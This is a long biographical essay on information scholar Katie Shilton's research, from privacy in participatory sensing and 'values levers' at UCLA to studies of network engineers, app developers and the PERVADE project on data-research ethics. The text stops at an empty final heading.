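# Katie Shilton: career and research from UCLA participatory sensing to the TRAILS institute

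## UCLA, participatory sensing and the dissertation, 2005–2011

Katie Shilton is a professor in the University of Maryland's College of Information, where she studies the ethics of technology and of data about people. She leads the Ethics & Values in Design Lab and, according to the university's profile *Katie Shilton*, is a co-principal investigator (co-PI) of TRAILS, a federally funded institute for trustworthy artificial intelligence. A co-PI shares responsibility for a grant with the principal investigator (PI).

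Shilton took a BA in history and German studies at Oberlin College in 2003 and then worked for two years at the Center for Women & Enterprise in Boston, according to her doctoral dissertation, *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (2011). In 2006 she was an archivist intern at the Wende Museum in Culver City, California, and in 2007 she completed a master's degree in library and information science at UCLA, specialising in archival studies. She wrote with Ramesh Srinivasan, later a member of her doctoral committee, about a South Asian community information system and about participatory methods for multicultural archives.

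At UCLA, Shilton met faculty members who were asking whether digital systems keep too much, and she joined Leah Lievrouw and Jean-François Blanchette in a project on the social benefits of forgetting. She told UCLA, for its alumni profile *Katie Shilton*, that she had never considered the question as an archivist. It led her to information policy and privacy, and she stayed at UCLA for a PhD under Christine Borgman. Borgman already had ties to an engineering centre that was turning mobile phones into sensors, and through her Shilton found the laboratory where she spent the next four years.

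### Participatory sensing at CENS

The Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS) had funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and more than 300 affiliated members on five campuses. Its earlier work put sensors into natural environments. About thirty students, staff and faculty at UCLA worked on a newer approach that CENS named "participatory sensing", in which people use their own phones to record their surroundings, movements or habits.

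The Personal Environmental Impact Report (PEIR) was one such system. A volunteer carried a phone through an ordinary day. Its software recorded the phone's location every thirty seconds using GPS and cell towers and sent the readings to a CENS server, keeping almost nothing on the phone itself. The server inferred from these readings whether the person was walking, cycling, driving or riding a bus. It then combined the route and activity with air-quality and weather data for Southern California to estimate the person's carbon footprint and exposure to particulate matter. The volunteer saw the results on a website.

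Other projects also sent sensor data to a server and displayed the results on a screen. Biketastic recorded cyclists' routes and used the phone's accelerometer and microphone to measure road roughness and noise, so that riders could find better routes across Los Angeles. AndWellness asked people short questions about stress, sleep or eating, at set times or when they reached a place such as a bar, and let them review patterns in their answers with a clinician.

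The inference step made these systems both useful and dangerous. A list of coordinates means little to its owner until a model turns it into a commute or a pollution estimate, but anyone who holds the list can see where the owner sleeps and works. CENS knew about such risks before Shilton arrived. An early project, DietSense, photographed people's meals, and the laboratory's director recalled that pictures of breakfast at home could catch people half dressed. In a pilot test of automatic image capture, a participant walked into a locker room with the phone around his neck, still taking pictures. Designers had to search the database by hand to find and erase them. There was no security breach and the software worked as intended, but the other people in the room had not agreed to be photographed.

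Team members and outside advisers pressed the point, and in 2007 CENS hired Shilton specifically to work on privacy. An ethics-education grant paid her salary and supported her doctoral research, and she also credits the NSF with supporting that research. She had a desk among the engineers, went to their design meetings, wrote papers with them and joined them for drinks and films.

### Privacy as something people do

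Her closest collaborators were Deborah Estrin, a computer scientist, Jeff Burke, who combined engineering with work in the arts, and Mark Hansen, a statistician. Their first task was to decide what "privacy" meant in a system whose whole purpose was to collect personal data. Shilton, Burke and colleagues (2008), in *Achieving Participatory Privacy Regulation*, treated it as a continuing process in which people control access to themselves and to information about themselves, differently in different settings. A single consent form or on/off switch cannot capture that. They gave CENS designers five guidelines:

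- treat participants as researchers who understand and answer for their data;
- involve them in the design;
- let them control capture, storage, sharing and retention;
- collect as little as possible and keep it open to audit;
- use policy where technology cannot do the job.

Before Biketastic, CENS had worked with the nonprofit Livable Places to document conditions for pedestrians and cyclists in two Los Angeles neighbourhoods, and was planning a system for bicycle commuters called CycleSense. Shilton, Ramanathan and colleagues (2008) argued in *Participatory Design of Sensing Networks* that cyclists who helped to build the system would contribute local knowledge, understand where their data went and set their own privacy defaults. They also asked how an academic laboratory that has to publish could justify "a slower, stickier design process", and answered only that they hoped the slowness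 would bring innovation.

The next year, Shilton (2009) took the problem to a wider computing audience in *Four Billion Little Brothers?*, warning that phones could become "the most widespread embedded surveillance tools in history" because acquaintances or authorities might coerce people into disclosing what their phones had recorded. By *Technology Development with an Agenda* (2010), her subject had widened from privacy to how an outsider might bring social values into engineering work. After leaving UCLA, she returned to sensing in *Ethical Issues in Participatory Sensing* (2012), written with Estrin.

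### The laboratory as a field site

Shilton's dissertation belongs to "values in design", the study of how social values such as privacy or fairness enter technologies as people make them. She asked which values the CENS team discussed and agreed on, what in the daily work brought those values up, how the values changed the technology, and how designers and outsiders could make them a regular part of design.

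Shilton worked as a participant observer for two years, mostly between September 2008 and September 2010, and took notes on more than 500 hours of contact with designers. She interviewed all thirty members of the participatory sensing team (eight staff, four faculty, two postdoctoral scholars, eleven graduate students and five undergraduates) for about an hour each. She also analysed 25 of the team's publications, leaving out those on which she was first author because their focus on values would have skewed the set.

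Shilton then coded the material, labelling passages by theme. One group of labels marked practices and people, such as mentors, internal tests, users and funding. Another marked moments when somebody named, defended or acted on a value. Where a passage had labels from both groups, she looked for what had started the conversation. A fellow graduate student coded three of the interviews independently, and the two compared their disagreements.

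Shilton concentrated on four "anti-surveillance values". Privacy covered control of data, access to it and its security. Consent began with signed forms and grew into participation, the idea that people should help run the sensing and read the results. Equity concerned who gains from data collection and who bears the risk. Forgetting meant collecting little data and deleting it on time. CENS leaders had already raised some of these concerns, and Shilton brought in others from the scholarly literature on surveillance.

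The engineers found equity the hardest to see from their own position. In 2008 CENS presented its technology to Communities for a Better Environment, an environmental justice group in East Los Angeles. The participants were youth leaders of high-school age from a predominantly Latino neighbourhood. Once they realised that the phones would track their location, they were sure the police would demand the data, and their answer was "No way". One meeting cannot show what East Los Angeles thought, but the objection was sound because no specific law protected such data and a court could subpoena it. Better passwords would not have solved that problem. A graduate student, by contrast, told Shilton that the people in his studies "just don't care" about being monitored, but by his own account he was talking mainly about students on the UCLA campus.

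### Values levers

Shilton found her main idea when she asked the students who was in charge of the personal data in their projects and they could not tell her. One asked why it mattered. Another did not know where his data had gone and supposed it was "washing around" in a database. They had lost sight of the data because their research focused on systems issues such as algorithms, storage and battery life, not because they were careless.

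Shilton noticed that certain ordinary activities brought the data back into view. She called them values levers, meaning practices that open a discussion of social values during design and help a team agree on those values as design criteria. This emphasis on agreement distinguishes her idea from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's older concept of the "boundary object", which lets different groups work together without reaching consensus. Earlier writers on values in design had argued that designers' values shape their daily work, and Shilton argued that the routines of this work also shape which values end up in the technology.

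She identified eight levers at CENS: testing the software on oneself and colleagues, working in interdisciplinary teams, designing around constraints, seeking feedback from users, advocacy by leaders, dealing with institutional rules, advocacy by a team member hired to think about values, and winning funding. She judged that self-testing, interdisciplinary work and the dedicated advocate did the most to produce both agreement and actual features.

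Shilton's most vivid example came from self-testing. At a team meeting, a graduate student whom Shilton calls L. displayed a map of her own location traces, which showed everyone that she had been cutting through car parks and petrol stations to beat the rush-hour traffic. She took the map down at once, and her colleagues teased her for weeks. L. later attributed some of her interest in privacy to being teased about another test, which had shown a colleague that she had not left home all weekend. The team ran the tests to find bugs, not to teach ethics. Testing can also dull the reaction it provokes. A staff member who gasped when she first saw her home and workplace on a map told Shilton that she had since relaxed and it was "no big deal".

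Statisticians had a similar effect by repeatedly asking what the data could support. When a student wanted to map where people on campus threw things away, the team's lead statistician pointed out that there was no baseline to compare against. Discussing what a dataset could show readily led to discussing who should see it.

The institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects before it begins, was less effective. UCLA's board exempted most of the few CENS projects that came before it. One student complained that it had approved the most invasive study he could think of and objected only that a form was not kept in a locked cabinet. He and others lost respect for the process. Students left much of the paperwork to a staff member, so the ethical questions went to her instead of being discussed in design meetings. Shilton concluded that a lever has to work from inside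 the design process, and she recommended putting engineers and statisticians on review boards.

User feedback also gave mixed results. It worked best at the offices of AIDS Project Los Angeles, where HIV-positive people discussed whether they would report sexual behaviour and drug use through AndWellness. Their answers depended on who was asking, for what purpose, and whether a password protected the replies. Several feared that the police would read their phones. The discussion gave the postdoctoral researcher who sat in a concrete sense of how privacy depends on context, which the team had until then discussed only in the abstract.

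### From a value to a feature

Privacy was the value the CENS team developed furthest, and its development shows what Shilton meant by translation. Having agreed on privacy as a value, the team needed design principles for it. Over several papers, the original five guidelines became four principles: participants keep control of their raw data, they stay engaged with it over time, they can understand it, and the system collects no more than the research needs.

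Turning principles into software was harder. In 2008 Shilton drew up a chart that followed data through seven stages, from capture to reuse, and matched each stage to features the engineers might build. As far as she knew, nobody ever used it. She had made it on her own, without using the engineers' terms or knowing much about how they worked.

The Personal Data Vault did better because they built it together. In the early CENS systems, a phone sent its data straight to the application's servers, so the developers held all of it. The vault added a protected online store between the phone and the servers. The individual controlled this store and decided what data to pass on and in how much detail. L. took on the development and made the sharing filters the subject of her computer science dissertation.

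An email exchange between Shilton and L. shows the translation in detail. L. could not see what the principle of understandable data required beyond a nicer picture. Shilton gave her an example she could work with, in which a user shares her commuting routes with PEIR but shares with AndWellness only the places where she answers its questions. Each choice seems modest, but the two sets of data combined could reveal journeys the user never meant to disclose, so the vault should warn her.

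Yet the vault, the clearest example of a value becoming a technology, was still a prototype in 2011. The director thought it needed three people, but one person did most of the technical work, which shows how few resources a laboratory may give such a project. A member of the AndWellness team said that the vault had "vanished" from its plans, leaving the phones connected directly to the database.

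### Testing the argument

Designers made less progress on forgetting, or deleting old data. The PEIR team agreed early on to keep raw location data for only six months. But staff left, paper deadlines arrived, and the team rushed to get the system running for a national technology exhibition, so they postponed the retention plan and never carried it out. Shilton and the laboratory's leaders tried to get designers to commit to deletion dates on other projects, and were frustrated. Some designers and clients wanted to keep data in case it held something unexpected, and many engineers considered a system "functional" if it could collect data, even if it could not delete any. The levers led designers to discuss forgetting, and even agree to it, but they did not build it. Smaller measures did remain, such as a location cache that discarded stale records.

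Shilton's double role is a more awkward problem. She helped name the values, argued for them in meetings, and then looked for them in her notes. She compared this to a Möbius strip and admitted she found it very difficult to separate the values she had found at CENS from those she had brought. Two of the people she studied sat on her dissertation committee. She ranks advocacy by someone in her own position among the most effective levers, but she bases this partly on interviews with friends who, she concedes, could not be completely honest with her about her work.

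The publications offer a partial check on Shilton's account. Nine of the 25 papers had sections on privacy, and she co-authored only two of those nine, so the topic did not depend on her being a co-author, though her colleagues had been hearing from her every week. The interviews also contain evidence against it. The postdoctoral researcher on AndWellness called it a relief to have an expert in the room, because "we don't have to think about it". Shilton acknowledged that her presence increased discussion of values but moved responsibility for them away from the engineers, which is nearly the opposite of what a lever is meant to do.

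CENS hired a privacy researcher because its director and several colleagues already cared about privacy, though one senior professor told Shilton it was an illusion. These leaders also made students run each other's software, brought statisticians into the team and chose projects with a public purpose. That makes it hard to separate the effects of these practices from the influence of the leaders who insisted on them. Self-testing seems the most likely to work elsewhere, since software firms already do it and people can be embarrassed by the results whether or not their leaders care about privacy. But when L.'s colleagues teased her, privacy was already a respected research topic in the laboratory, so the leaders may have influenced that case too.

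Shilton acknowledged most of these limits. She described CENS as an exceptional setting and wrote that a researcher who repeated her work would be unlikely to generate the same findings. She claimed that her conclusions held for the designers she had studied, and that other scholars now had concrete activities to look for in places where values are harder to see. She also said that her data could not prove that levers cause anyone to consider values. Yet her closing chapter calls levers necessary but not sufficient conditions at CENS, which goes too far because a study of one laboratory, with no comparison, cannot establish necessity. To address the limits, she proposed comparisons with industrial design teams and a study of a setting that gives these values little weight.

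Shilton published the argument as a journal article, "Values Levers", in 2013. That April she presented it in a talk at the University of Maryland, MITH's *Finding Values Levers* (2013), drawing on a second participant-observation study as well as the one at CENS. She later studied the same question among mobile-app developers, including in Shilton and Greene's *Because Privacy*.

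## Maryland and the study of ethics in technical work, 2011–2018

After her PhD in 2011, Shilton moved to the University of Maryland's College of Information Studies. She was an assistant professor there by April 2013, when she gave her talk at MITH. She was an associate professor by 2017 and a full professor by late 2024. The college became the College of Information on 1 June 2024 (University of Maryland College of Information, *News Release*, 2024).

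Her group at Maryland is the Ethics and Values in Design (EViD) Lab, whose website opened in April 2015. According to the lab, its members study how values, rules, work practices and material constraints together shape the ethics of new technologies. The NSF, Google and the university programme UMD ADVANCE have funded it. The lab also makes teaching games, including one about privacy and one about content moderation.

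### Engineers of a future internet

Shilton began her second participant-observation study in August 2011, with a team trying to replace the internet's basic protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Today a computer sends its request to the address of a particular machine. Under Named Data Networking (NDN), it asks for a piece of data by name, and any machine that holds a copy can supply it, so copies spread across many servers. Because anyone could be the supplier, each piece of data needs a digital signature to prove who produced it. Researchers on ten campuses worked on NDN, with more than $13.5 million from the NSF over seven years.

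The NSF expected a new internet to have political consequences and paid Shilton to discuss them with the project's leaders. A council of outside computer ethics scholars also met the team twice a year. Over three years she joined dozens of conference calls, travelled to the team's general meetings and interviewed nine principal investigators, two graduate students and two staff members. She collected about 50 hours of field notes and transcripts, far less than she had collected at CENS.

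Neither intervention worked well. Shilton (2018) reported in *Engaging Values Despite Neutrality* that conversations about values were infrequent and rarely led the engineers to consider a different design. This was partly because the team had to write routing protocols and a code library before anyone could build an application, so most members went several years without using anything that ran on NDN. The first programs were toy applications with no serious security, and one investigator who had run them all could not claim to have learned anything from them.

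The engineers also struggled to say who their users were. A protocol's direct users are the programmers who write applications for it, but everyone who goes online uses it indirectly. One investigator thought the early presentations were so derogatory about ordinary users that he responded with a slide showing the user as Darth Vader.

Others objected that the effects of NDN would depend on companies, regulators and application programmers. When Shilton drafted a paper on its policy implications, an investigator complained of "hand-wavy" sentences claiming that NDN would affect some value without explaining how. The same person doubted that architecture mattered much to privacy compared with regulation and business models. Shilton counts this attitude as a barrier to reflection, but it is also a serious position on what determines privacy, and her study does not refute it. After long drafting,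 Shilton, Burke and colleagues (2016) published the paper as *Anticipating Policy and Social Implications of Named Data Networking*. They argued that NDN could give consumers more options for free speech, privacy and anonymity, while raising new problems about how long data persist and whether anyone can remove them from the network.

### Why the engineers called it neutral

Many team members called the architecture neutral, meaning people could use it for good or ill, yet they also argued heatedly about whether it could resist government surveillance. Shilton traced the contradiction to interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. Internet engineers have long followed the "end-to-end principle", which keeps the network simple and puts complicated functions in the applications at its edges. A network built this way can carry applications nobody has thought of yet,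 and engineers commonly call it neutral towards the data it transmits. Shilton came to see the team's claims of neutrality as a defence of interoperability, which is itself a value and can conflict with others, such as security.

Shilton's reading explains why people who called their work neutral still argued over surveillance. But it is an inference, and some of the remarks she quotes have a simpler explanation. When an outsider asked which features of NDN might enable wiretapping, one investigator complained about the workload, saying that a team burdened with every possible consequence could hardly do anything.

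The engineers did discuss values when they were working on something specific. An investigator working on networks between cars realised that vehicles with brief, patchy connections would have to send some data first, and the team later considered fairness when discussing congestion. After a student wrote a crude file-sharing program, colleagues rebuilt it and asked who has the right to use a given identity. A staff member who set up a webcam to test NDN video noticed that it was pointing at high-school interns, whose images the network would copy from server to server. Some staff turned their cameras to the ceiling or the window.

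Encryption was the most persistent source of ethical questions for the engineers. NDN relies on cryptographic keys, and somebody has to distribute them and cancel those that are no longer safe. One staff member needed two months to get a basic scheme working on the small test network. When the team explained its plans for verifying content worldwide, a senior NSF adviser offered them a sign reading "magic happens here". The engineers could not postpone deciding whom a user should trust, because the network would not work without an answer.

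Shilton concluded that engineers reflect on values when they experience a technology's social side, which she calls "praxis" after the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. She also concluded that outsiders should prefer such experience to imagined scenarios, but her evidence does not separate experience from imagination as neatly as she suggests. *Blended, not Bossy*, an earlier article on ethics roles by Shilton and Anderson, presented the same work on car networks as an example of successfully imagining users. Experience also has its own bias, as Shilton acknowledged. The team's examples were reading the *New York Times* and escaping rush-hour traffic, which are familiar to American network engineers but poorly represent the uses of a global internet.

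Values were harder to raise in the NDN project than at CENS and came up less often, even with a council of experts to help. Self-testing prompted discussion in both places, which strengthens the case for it. Shilton attributed most of the difference to the nature of infrastructure. She decided that the "levers" metaphor suited infrastructure badly because these engineers had to piece together many distant users and settings. But CENS staff worked side by side, whereas the NDN team met mostly by video and telephone. Shilton and Koepfler (2013) had found that the team's face-to-face retreats encouraged interdisciplinary work and then discussion of moral values. Because the two cases differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show how much of the gap comes from infrastructure and how much from distance.

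### App developers and the CAREER award

Shilton next studied programmers who handle users' data directly. In 2015 she began a five-year project funded by a CAREER award, the NSF's most prestigious award for junior faculty. UCLA reported a grant of $128,140, which was probably a first instalment. The *CAREER* project page at the University of Maryland College of Information lists the total as $499,136.

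US regulators relied on "privacy by design", the idea that developers should build in protections from the start. Tools for doing so existed, but few developers adopted them. Shilton wanted to know how app developers define privacy and security, which work practices lead them to protect data, and whether better tools could encourage those practices. She planned surveys and field experiments, followed by toolkits for developers. The developers she had already interviewed "absolutely care", she told UCLA, but security costs money and slows a small company down, and developers struggle to know what effective privacy would be.

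Shilton first looked for an answer in what developers wrote to one another. In *Linking Platforms, Practices, and Developer Ethics* (2017), she and Daniel Greene, then at Microsoft Research, analysed two online forums, iPhoneDevSDK for Apple's iOS and XDA for Google's Android. They searched for threads that discussed privacy and kept all 155 from the Apple forum and every third of the 485 from the much larger Android forum. They then labelled the passages by theme and looked for ordinary tasks that had prompted the discussions.

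On the Apple forum, ethical arguments usually began with the App Store. Apple reviews every app before selling it, and developers whose apps it had rejected asked on the forum why. In 2010 a small French company complained that Apple had refused its call recorder while allowing a similar one, and a veteran told the newcomer that he should have known better. Discussion peaked in 2011, after Apple had published its first review guidelines. Technical limits also led to ethical arguments. When a new member asked how to film through an iPhone without the user's knowledge, some replies gave technical advice, but many disapproved.

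Google did not screen Android apps in this way, and skilled hobbyists did some of the checking. One asked why a children's painting app needed the child's location and the parent's account data, and the developer removed those permissions. Other privacy discussions started with users' requests for new features, but most started because a developer was using privacy protections to advertise an app. On both platforms, developers also started discussing privacy when they considered analytics software, which reports how people use an app, or dealt with advertising companies.

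The arguments differed little between the forums. Developers told stories about spyware and lawsuits, treated invading privacy as plainly wrong, or pointed to practical gains such as longer battery life. The practical arguments often persuaded where the moral ones failed. When users objected that an Android app was tracking them, its developer kept tracking them but offered to send the data over Wi-Fi to save their mobile data.

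That exchange shows the main weakness of counting conversations. Shilton and Greene cite tests in which 49% of Android apps and 25% of iOS apps shared personally identifying information. Yet the Android forum had the wider range of triggers for privacy discussions and, in their judgement, the more creative privacy solutions. They believe Apple's review explains the lower leakage on iOS. If so, a platform's rules may protect more people than lively debate among developers does, though the forum data cannot test this. The sample also contains only threads in which privacy came up, so it can show that an App Store rejection may start a discussion, but not how many rejections pass without one.

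In a companion article, *Platform Privacies*, Greene and Shilton asked what iOS and Android developers meant by privacy. Greene explained the contrast in the Social Media Collective's *How do mobile devs make privacy work?* (2017). Apple's somewhat capricious reviews acted as an "invisible fence", and iOS developers worked together to guess what Apple would allow. Android developers treated privacy as self-defence against Google and others, which served users who could modify their phones much better than it served average users.

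A Google Faculty Research Award and NSF money helped pay for the forum study. Shilton and Greene disclosed Google's funding and stated that the company had neither approved nor influenced the results, which were not very favorable to Android. The university's review board had classed the posts as public data that needed no further review, but Shilton and Greene changed usernames and reworded quotations because forum members might not expect to appear in a study. Shilton pursued this problem on a larger scale in PERVADE, a project she led from 2017.

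The forum study did not include the promised experiments, which Shilton and Greene were building as classroom simulations. Teams would decide what data an app should collect while seeking App Store approval, choosing permissions and answering users. Shilton and Greene hoped to measure the effect of each lever by varying the exercise.

### Security research and sensitive archives

In August 2016 the NSF funded two more projects (EViD Lab, 2017). In one, Shilton, Megan Finn, Jevin West and Franziska Roesner used historical and bibliometric methods to trace how computer security researchers developed their ethical norms. Shilton and Finn went on to study the Menlo Report, a set of guidelines for research on information and communication technology. A group of computer scientists, lawyers and government officials started work on the report in 2009 and published it in 2012, according to the University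 of Maryland College of Information's *Navigating Controversy in Computing Research*. Security conferences still refer authors to it, although the US Department of Homeland Security has archived it without a replacement.

The other project, with Douglas Oard and Jimmy Lin, addressed a problem close to Shilton's training as an archivist. Archives hold large collections of email that they cannot open to readers because some messages are private and reviewing them by hand is slow. The team wanted a search engine that finds relevant messages but withholds sensitive ones. Wickner (2017) gathered the privacy concerns of archivists who had processed such collections, and *Search with Discretion* (Iqbal, Shilton and colleagues, 2021) applied value-sensitive design to the examples used to train the software. In later tests, Oard's group got better results by modelling relevance and sensitivity together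 than by searching first and filtering afterwards. However, the sensitivity judgements for the email in those tests were based on two invented characters, an engineer and a professor, and real correspondents might judge differently.

### Who should be responsible for ethics?

By the middle of the decade, Shilton had worked on three engineering projects as a "values advocate", the role she first held at CENS. The third, PHeNoM, was developing chips and phone readers for home blood tests. She told a long-time technical collaborator that merely informing a project could feel "bossy", and the collaborator suggested "blended" instead. Shilton and Anderson took the title of *Blended, not Bossy* (2017) from this exchange. The paper compares four answers to the question of who should look after ethics in design.

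Shilton and Anderson begin with participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help to build it and bring their own values. They consider this the most democratic arrangement, but users can judge only what they understand. When CENS showed cyclists a prototype of its route-planning app, few worried about privacy, and some developers took this as proof that cyclists did not care. But the prototype had shown them only the screens, not how the system would store their movements or who might steal the records. Users may also share their society's blind spots, and they do not always value what they should. Commercial firms also rarely practise participatory design in full.

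A values advocate can supply some of the missing knowledge. Advocates know the literature, notice when openness is likely to conflict with privacy, and can turn an abstract principle into a feature. On PHeNoM, they asked the engineers how a patient would interpret vitamin levels drawn on a larger or smaller scale. But advocates tend to start with a list of values, often Western ones, and a team may treat the advocate as the sole authority on ethics or as an excuse not to consult users. Shilton and Anderson also found that winning a distant team's trust took years.

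Values levers avoid that expense by making reflection part of ordinary work such as testing. But they don't supply expertise, and colleagues who share an assumption are unlikely to question it however often they test their software.

The last of the four models is to train engineers to be "moral exemplars" themselves, a term from the computing-ethics scholar Chuck Huff for professionals whose peers recognise them as ethical leaders. At CENS, such leaders used their authority and control of funding, and required an ethics check before anyone borrowed equipment. Shilton and Anderson think this model may be the most efficient, but it would depend on universities teaching ethics seriously, and few graduate computing programmes required even one full course.

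Shilton and Anderson conclude that teams need all four, in proportions that depend on the setting, and that ethics should be "somebody's job". This is sensible, but they do not say who should decide in the hardest case, when users, advocates and engineers disagree.

Shilton widened the argument in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (2018), a review of thirty years of research in the field, which studies how people use technology and how to design it for them. She wrote it when biased algorithms and social media's part in the 2016 US election were in the news, and many readers wanted rules for avoiding harm. Her main claim is that no clear rules exist, or the field would have found them long ago. People and systems affect each other in ways designers cannot fully predict, it is hard even to list everyone affected, and scholars still dispute what a value is and whose values should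 count.

Shilton therefore puts her hopes in methods meant for everyday workplaces. Besides values levers and advocates, the monograph covers designers' toolkits and programmes that place social researchers in laboratories, and it draws on her own observations of design teams. Interest in the subject had grown, with papers mentioning "human values" in the main computing library rising from 20 in 2000 to 113 in 2010 and more than 210 by 2017, although Shilton noted that after 2010 their number no longer grew faster than scholarly publishing as a whole.

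## PERVADE and the ethics of research on people's data, 2016–2023

In 2008 researchers published an anonymised dataset of students' Facebook friendships and activities. Within days, outsiders worked out which university the students attended and identified some of them. In 2014 Facebook and academic researchers reported an experiment on whether emotions spread through the site, and people objected to "living in a lab" without knowing it.

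American rules for research on human subjects come from a time when researchers usually met the people they studied. A national commission wrote the Belmont Report in 1979, after revelations about unjust studies in medicine and psychology. It named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing risks against benefits) and justice in choosing participants. Federal regulations called the Common Rule turned these principles into duties, which institutional review boards (IRBs) oversee. But the Common Rule makes an exception for publicly available data, so a researcher who automatically collects a million posts from web pages may never need a board's approval or anyone's consent. Shilton had encountered this exception when Maryland's board required no further review of her study of app-developer forums.

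### What researchers thought they owed people

*Beyond the Belmont Principles* (2016), by Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab, all at Maryland, reports a survey of researchers who used online data. They asked the researchers what they did and what they considered ethical, and examined how much the answers varied. They based the questions partly on 20 interviews, emailed invitations to about 2,800 people connected with eight computing conferences, and advertised the survey on mailing lists. In April and May 2015 they collected 263 responses, about three-quarters from research-focused academics and 62% from people in the United States.

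Only 22% of respondents thought that collecting online data always required informed consent, but 52% thought so for personal information and 65% for potentially sensitive information. In practice, 35.6% had never used online data without consent, while 34.8% did so often or very often. Respondents also disagreed about what "public" meant. One thought it was acceptable to use anything visible without logging in. A computer science professor generally avoided scraping even public sites, because research might be too far removed from the setting in which people had posted.

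Respondents agreed more about how to treat people after collecting their data. Of those surveyed, 91.5% would remove a person from a dataset on request, and 87.1% thought researchers should ask colleagues about their ethical practices. But people can ask for removal only if they know they are in the dataset, so Vitak and colleagues recommended openness with the people studied. The three researchers reported that they disagreed among themselves about deceiving participants and breaking a website's terms of service.

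In the interviews, researchers had tended to blame other disciplines. One said that many computer scientists "see no problem with scraping public data anywhere". In the survey, however, discipline did not predict how strongly people endorsed nine formal ethical practices, and all the personal characteristics in the analysis together explained about 2% of the variation. Vitak and colleagues concluded that their data "disprove" the idea of a split between disciplines or between universities and industry. That is too strong for a survey with only 35 industry researchers and a response rate below 10%, but the results did give researchers little reason to treat ethics as another discipline's problem.

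### The project and its money

Shilton later said of the survey that "no one agreed on research ethics in this space", although it had found agreement on removal. The disagreement explains why she next pursued a larger study. According to PERVADE's *The Project*, the idea for that study came out of a 2016 summer institute run by an NSF-supported research network. The NSF funded it in August 2017 as Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research, or PERVADE. "Pervasive data" means data about people generated through their everyday use of digital services and devices, from search histories to the records of a smart refrigerator.

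Shilton was the principal investigator, and Jessica Vitak joined her from Maryland. The other members were:

- Matthew Bietz, an informatics researcher at the University of California, Irvine;
- Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder;
- Jacob Metcalf of the Data & Society Research Institute;
- Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University;
- Michael Zimmer, an information studies scholar then at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and later at Marquette University.

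The six institutions shared $3 million, according to UMD Right Now's *UMD-Led Project Awarded $3M NSF Grant to Study Big Data Ethics* (2017). The University of Maryland College of Information's *Collaborative Research* page lists Maryland's award as $972,610. The grant was to run for four years, but the project continued until 2023.

Shilton called the existing situation an "ethically questionable free-for-all in research and marketing". Earlier scholars had mostly reasoned from first principles, with little evidence about what people expected or what researchers did. PERVADE therefore studied the data, the users, the researchers and the regulators. Its members asked how to measure the risk in a dataset, what makes people willing to contribute to research, how existing codes of ethics could fit computing, and how review boards were coping.

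### Awareness and power

The project's main theoretical statement was *Excavating Awareness and Power in Data Science* (Shilton, Moss et al., 2021), written by eight authors, most of them PERVADE investigators. It argued that informed consent was a poor fit for much of this research. Lawmakers and ethicists had designed consent for physicians, who owe a duty of care to their patients, whereas a data scientist usually has no relationship with the people in a dataset. Consent also works best when people give it rarely, have a lot at stake and can easily picture the harm, but few people can picture what might follow from a stranger analysing their old posts.

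They looked for an alternative in ethnography, the close observation of people in their own surroundings. Ethnographers have served colonial governments and carried out some notorious studies. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys observed sexual encounters between men in public toilets, hid that he was a researcher, and traced the men through their licence plates. His work improved public attitudes to homosexuality but damaged trust in sociology. Since then, ethnographers have routinely sought permission to enter a community, shown participants what they have written and offered something in return. They also "study up", which means studying people at least as powerful as themselves.

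Data scientists can study people without meeting them, so Shilton and colleagues asked them to reflect deliberately on awareness and power. For awareness, the team sorted digital traces by whether people create them intentionally and whether they are public. A text message to a spouse is a "secret" and a tweet is a "broadcast". Smart thermostat readings are "espionage", because the device collects them automatically and in private, and street camera footage is "exhaust". People who tweet know the tweet exists but may not expect a researcher to use it. A thermostat's owner may not know the readings are recorded at all, so the researcher has more to explain.

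Reflecting on power means asking whether a study will make people more vulnerable, who gains from it, and whether members of the group being studied should help run it. Researchers should also be open about any partnership with a platform and consider whether a government might buy or subpoena the data. Teenagers in East Los Angeles had raised a similar concern with CENS in 2008.

The paper allows exceptions. Researchers may owe less notice to legislators, technology companies and others whose power calls for public scrutiny, and they may need to study violent or hateful groups covertly because these groups threaten researchers. This is reasonable, but a researcher may have to collect people's data before deciding whether they belong to a hateful group, and so whether collecting it was justified. Shilton and colleagues admit that judging power is hard and refer readers to feminist, anti-racist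 and anti-colonial theory, which will help only those who already find it persuasive. They had no means of enforcement and hoped that journal and conference reviewers would start looking for this kind of reflection in papers.

### What users expected

PERVADE's surveys tested how much people care about knowing that their data is being collected. Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, in *When research is the context* (2023), recruited 1,212 American adults in September 2020: 407 who used dating apps, 402 who used Instagram and 403 who used Reddit. Each read 35 short scenarios in which someone collected their data. The scenarios varied at random in who collected the data, what they collected, why, and whether they told the user. Respondents gave each scenario two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how concerning it was and one for how appropriate it was.

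The design follows Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people judge a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Some results fit the theory well. Reddit and Instagram users were especially uneasy about researchers predicting their sexuality, but dating-app users, who often disclose it, were not. On all three platforms, people were least comfortable with law enforcement collecting their data. They also objected more to the use of private messages than to the use of likes or votes.

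Consent made a difference everywhere. These are the average ratings for how appropriate a use was:

| What the researchers do | Dating apps | Instagram | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for consent first | 69.5 | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| Share results with the public | 68.3 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| Tell the user afterwards | 67.2 | 57.1 | 55.1 |
| Never tell the user | 66.0 | 55.2 | 51.2 |

The averages reported by Gilbert and colleagues don't clearly support their claim that consent had the greatest impact on all three platforms. On Instagram, asking first instead of never telling people raised the average rating by less than five points, while changing the purpose from predicting sexuality to combating harassment raised it by almost eleven. Average ratings also varied more by purpose than by consent on the other two platforms. The comparison is rough because the scenarios included eleven purposes but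 only four levels of awareness, so purpose had more chances to produce an unusually high or low average. It is safer to conclude that people consistently prefer researchers to ask, and that why researchers want the data may matter as much.

Another oddity is that dating-app users gave the scenarios an average of 69 for concern and 67 for appropriateness. They may tolerate uses that worry them, or they may tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Shilton has continued this line of work with Anna Lenhart. *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways?* (Lenhart and Shilton, 2025) examines young adults' views of researchers' access to TikTok data as new laws begin to require platforms to share it.

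### One project through the tool

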